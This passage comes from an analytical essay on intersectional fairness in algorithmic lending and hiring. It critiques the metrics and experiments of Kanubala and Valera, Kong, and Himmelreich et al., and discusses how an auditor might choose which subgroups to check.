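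*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The risk with both is 3 percentage points higher than it would be if the two effects added, but about a fifth lower than if they multiplied.

They also point out that if both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. For the lender, no interaction in differences means $r_{BW} = r_{WW} + r_{BM} - r_{WM}$, and no interaction in ratios means $r_{BW} = r_{WW}\,r_{BM}/r_{WM}$. Both can hold only if

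$$(r_{WW} - r_{WM})(r_{BM} - r_{WM}) = 0,$$

that is, if either white women or Black men have the same rate as white men. Finding an interaction on some scale is therefore not very informative. Anyone who makes it the test of intersectional discrimination has to choose a scale first and defend the choice.

VanderWeele and Knol prefer differences when deciding whom to help. If the figures reflect cause and effect, removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cancers, compared with about 6 among 1,000 non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies the risk by more among non-smokers.

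### Kanubala and Valera's experiment

Kanubala and Valera argue that legal and social theory treats intersectional discrimination as a harm that cannot be divided into separate effects, such as those of race and sex. If current metrics respond to any large gap, they may be measuring something else. To test this, Kanubala and Valera generated five artificial datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each, split about evenly by sex and by race. Three coefficients controlled how much an applicant's sex, race, and the combination of the two each shifted the lender's decision.

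| Dataset | Sex | Race | Combination | Total for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Multiple (additive) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the lender's decisions: elift, slift, the size-weighted gap, and one minus the min-max ratio. Among the datasets with bias, scores were lowest for single-axis bias, followed by intersectional, multiple and compounded bias. They conclude that the metrics are more sensitive to additive than to non-additive discrimination, and that the metrics cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

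They are right that the metrics can't tell them apart, as the four lenders with the same 30-point gap show. The claim about sensitivity is much weaker, because the experiment did not make the two kinds of bias equally strong. The bias shifts decisions for three of the four cells in the additive dataset, but only for Black women in the intersectional one. The total coefficient for Black women is larger in the intersectional dataset. In the full model, sex and race can also affect education, income and loan terms, but the paper's tables don't give those coefficients. The different scores may therefore reflect how the datasets were built and not how the metrics work.

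A fairer comparison would hold the largest gap fixed. The next table does this for two of the lenders described earlier, assuming cells of equal size.

| | Shortfalls add up exactly | Only Black women fare worse |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the min-max ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\epsilon$ for slift | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $\epsilon$ for elift | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Largest size-weighted gap | 0.038 | 0.056 |

The additive lender scores lower on two of the metrics and higher on none. With three cells at 60%, the overall rate is higher, so Black women are further below it.

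Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each metric so that its lowest score across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. Because the lowest score becomes 0 whatever it was originally, the near-zero scores on the unbiased dataset are weak evidence for their claim that the metrics don't raise false alarms. Their sensitivity test is more useful. When they strengthened either kind of bias, all four metrics rose steadily, so the metrics respond to interactions.

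### A definition that excludes its own example

The intersectional dataset also fails to meet Kanubala and Valera's formal definition of purely intersectional discrimination, which is a non-zero interaction contrast with no marginal effects. This means that men and women have the same overall rate, and so do Black and white people. But they code being a woman and being Black as 1 and multiply the codes, so the combination term applies only to Black women. Changing only Black women's rate also changes the overall rates for women and for Black people. If Black women's rate falls from 60% to 30% and nobody else's changes, the rate for all women falls to 45% while men stay at 60%, which is compounded discrimination under the paper's definition.

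With cells of equal size, the definition holds only if Black women have the same rate as white men, and white women the same rate as Black men. It therefore covers the checkerboard classifier, which selects only Black men and white women. But it excludes the case of a lender who treats everyone alike except Black women, which is surely the plainest example of a harm specific to a combination. A better condition would compare the other three cells with white men and require that white women and Black men fare no worse. The dataset's combination term meets that condition.

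The largest gap detects the checkerboard, whose 100-point pairwise difference comes entirely from the interaction. But a classifier that selects every man and no woman also has a 100-point difference, and its interaction contrast is zero. An auditor who sees only the largest gap can tell in both cases that something is badly wrong, but not that the causes differ.

### Whether the source of a gap matters

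One reply to Kanubala and Valera is that a large gap matters whatever its source. If separate penalties for sex and race leave Black women with half the approval rate of white men, they lose as many loans as they would if a single penalty aimed only at them produced the same gap. *Understanding unequal ageing* also argues that intersectionality is a framework for understanding social power and differences between people, which the absence of a statistical interaction does not refute. It adds that health often differs greatly between intersectional subgroups, mostly because disadvantages add up.

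The whole gap is still worth measuring, because an auditor who reported only interactions would find no problem with the lender whose shortfalls add up exactly, even though it approves only 30% of Black women.

But the source does matter for the remedy. Suppose model A's developer removes a 10-point penalty that applies to all women and another that applies to all Black applicants. White women and Black men then reach 60%, but Black women reach only 50%, so the developer still has to find the cause of the remaining 10-point gap. The source can also matter in court, because, as Kanubala and Valera observe, people can bring a separate complaint about each separable disadvantage, while people harmed only at an intersection may have no claim, as the trial court held in the General Motors case.

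For two attributes, an auditor can calculate the interaction contrast from a table of the four rates. With ten two-valued attributes there are 1,013 possible interaction terms, and estimating them all is no easier than estimating the rates of all 1,024 cells. An interaction contrast also does not identify a cause. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that separate direct, indirect and interaction effects, but these require assumptions about how the attributes influence education, income and the decision.

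### Kong's dilemma

Even a full account of where each gap comes from would leave open which attributes to include. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that subgroup measures offer no satisfactory way to choose them. Many characteristics can affect how a model treats people, and any of them might need protection. If an auditor includes them all, the groups keep dividing until each contains one person. If the auditor stops earlier, some groups go unchecked, and Kong argues that any stopping point could be called arbitrary. Leaving groups out arbitrarily would repeat the fairness gerrymandering that subgroup measures are supposed to prevent.

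Kong illustrates this with a hiring algorithm trained on 25 years of a company's records. The company rarely promoted Asian women, so the algorithm learned to mark them down. Suppose it also learned to prefer Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The poor record of Asian women reflects discrimination, but that of the second group of men might be a coincidence, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether the company should protect these men as well.

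Kong's argument is weakest where it moves from "open to criticism" to "arbitrary". There are good reasons, including the history of racial exclusion, to audit for race and not for the coast on which someone studied, and Kong's example depends on the reader recognising them. But these reasons come from history, law and politics, and Kong is right that the formula cannot supply them. Gohar and Cheng similarly warn that measures which limit subgroups to those an algorithm can identify efficiently may contribute to the gerrymandering they are meant to solve.

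Sometimes the relevant category isn't in the data. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of going through airport body scanners as a nonbinary person. The operator has to choose "male" or "female", and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous either way. An audit based on the operators' choices would have no nonbinary subgroup, so it could not show the disparity, however large.

Kong also argues that dividing people by attributes draws attention away from how racism and sexism shape a system, for example through who collects the training images and whom technology companies hire. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) argues that fairness research often reduces intersectionality to subgroup fairness. These are fair warnings against relying on measurement alone, but measurement can still help. After the *Gender Shades* audit, the companies it named released new versions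 of their systems with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women. Kong accepts that reducing such disparities is a step forward.

The other criticism is that equal rates may not be fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy programme. Admitting a third of each group would mean ten men and one woman, which Kong says would reproduce Black women's severe underrepresentation in the field. Admitting two of the three women might be fairer, in Kong's view, but it would create a 33-point gap in admission rates. Whether Kong is right depends on what justice requires in admissions, and anyone who judges fairness by a measure that counts gaps in both directions alike has already assumed an answer.

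### Groups of one person

Adding attributes soon produces cells that contain only one person. With ten independent, two-valued, evenly split attributes, about 38% of model A's 1,000 applicants would be alone in their cell. With 15 attributes the share would be 97%, and with 20 nearly everyone would be alone.

A cell of one person has an approval rate of either 0% or 100%. If every applicant is in a separate cell, any lender that approves one applicant and refuses another has a largest pairwise difference of 100 points, a min-max ratio of 0 and an infinite $\epsilon$. Models A and B would get identical scores. The size-weighted gap has the opposite problem, because every model passes if the auditor checks only cells this small.

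More data would not always help, because if the attributes include everything a model uses to decide, everyone in a cell gets the same decision and the true rates are also 0% or 100%. A lender who looks only at income and debts would have a 100-point gap if an auditor treated both as protected attributes. The auditor therefore has to decide which characteristics are legitimate grounds for a decision before interpreting the largest gap.

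Kong adds that parity between individuals would no longer address race or sex in particular, even though bias against women of colour was the reason for looking at subgroups. A related difficulty in philosophy is the reference class problem. Each person belongs to many groups with different rates, and statistics alone cannot determine which group is the right one to judge them by. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies this problem to algorithmic fairness and discusses how to reconcile the statistical view of a group with the view of an actual person.

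### Judging each group against a minimum

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu, Lum and Veomett treat small groups as a problem of uncertainty. Leaving out age, they count 2,592 subgroups from three binary attributes, three gender values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. In their view, observed gaps between groups this small are meaningless, and a metric must account for how little data each rate is based on.

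They suggest asking whether a model works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. For a group of $n$ people with an observed accuracy of $m$, they calculate

$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

The "pessimist's" score is the lowest of the groups' lower limits, which is roughly the accuracy that the data support for every group. The "optimist's" score is the lowest of their upper limits, which is the highest accuracy that the data don't rule out for any group. Both apply the same standard to every group, and a developer can't improve either by making the model less accurate for the best-treated group.

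The scores still depend heavily on how finely the auditor divides people. Suppose a model is 60% accurate for a group of 100 people, with limits of 52% and 68%. If new attributes split the group into ten subgroups of ten people, each with the same 60% accuracy, the limits for each subgroup become 35% and 85%. If only the subgroups count, the pessimist's score falls and the optimist's rises, although the model has not changed.

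This affected Himmelreich and colleagues' own results. In 6 of the 18 datasets they analysed, the group that determined the pessimist's score had 12 members or fewer. In one dataset, that group was a single girl under 18 recorded as Hawaiian, and the formula gave a lower limit of about minus 11%, which is impossible for an accuracy. The method is a sensible way to express uncertainty about a given list of groups, but it does not help to choose the list. Himmelreich and colleagues mostly used the attributes that the datasets recorded as protected, and added age, sex and race where these were missing. They describe the metrics as illustrations and leave overlapping groups and corrections for multiple testing to later work.

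### Where to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to use the categories in discrimination law. They are public, and a fixed list makes unweighted scores comparable between companies. New York City, for example, requires auditors to check every combination of sex and race or ethnicity, and no other attribute. But legal lists can be long. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights names 17 grounds if alternatives such as "religion or belief" count separately, which would give 131,072 cells even if each ground had only two values. The article also introduces the grounds with "such as", so the list is not complete. Kong points out that the law can also lag behind. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent, and an audit limited to earlier legal categories would have left both out.

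Social theory can supply a reason to include or exclude each combination. An auditor might include Black women because there is evidence of how racism and sexism jointly affect them, and leave out graduates of West Coast universities because there is no comparable history. This fits Kong's view that researchers should study identities in relation to power. But it can miss disparities nobody expected. In the résumé experiment with GPT-3.5, the model scored Black women slightly higher than white men and Black men slightly lower. An auditor who had checked only Black women, on the theory that they face the greatest disadvantage, would have missed the lower scores for Black men.

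Consultation could uncover categories missing from both the law and the data. For a tool that predicts reoffending, Kong would involve defendants, prisoners, advocates, social workers, judges and lawyers. Gohar and Cheng also want a broader range of people to help design the measures. Consultation seems the best way to learn that a form offers no accurate option for nonbinary people. But someone still has to choose whom to consult, and very small groups may be absent from the meeting for the same reasons they are absent from the data. People can also name more combinations than an auditor could test.

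Statistical power gives a more definite limit, because the auditor stops dividing groups when they become too small to measure. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, show that some limit is necessary because six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations make 2,520 combinations, each of which may need a large sample. Wu et al. also find too little moral justification for ignoring the intersections, and suggest that decision makers explain their definition of fairness to the people it affects.

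Using statistical power to decide which groups count has a serious drawback, because disadvantage is one reason that groups are scarce in data. It also gives companies a reason not to collect more data on those groups. Himmelreich and colleagues make this point about size-weighted measures. If a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall, the group's weighted gap is 0.007 when it makes up 1% of the data. If the company collects enough records to bring the group up to 20%, with the same accuracies, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. (The paper prints 0.014, an arithmetic error.) With a tolerance of 0.05, the model would pass before the extra data and fail afterwards. In their tests on two benchmark datasets, Adult and a set of bank records, the weighted gap rose for every small subgroup as they added more of its members.

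Law, theory and consultation give reasons for caring about a group, while statistical power determines what an auditor can conclude about it. It therefore makes sense to choose the list on legal and social grounds before looking at the results, and to use statistical power only to decide which groups to report as unresolved.
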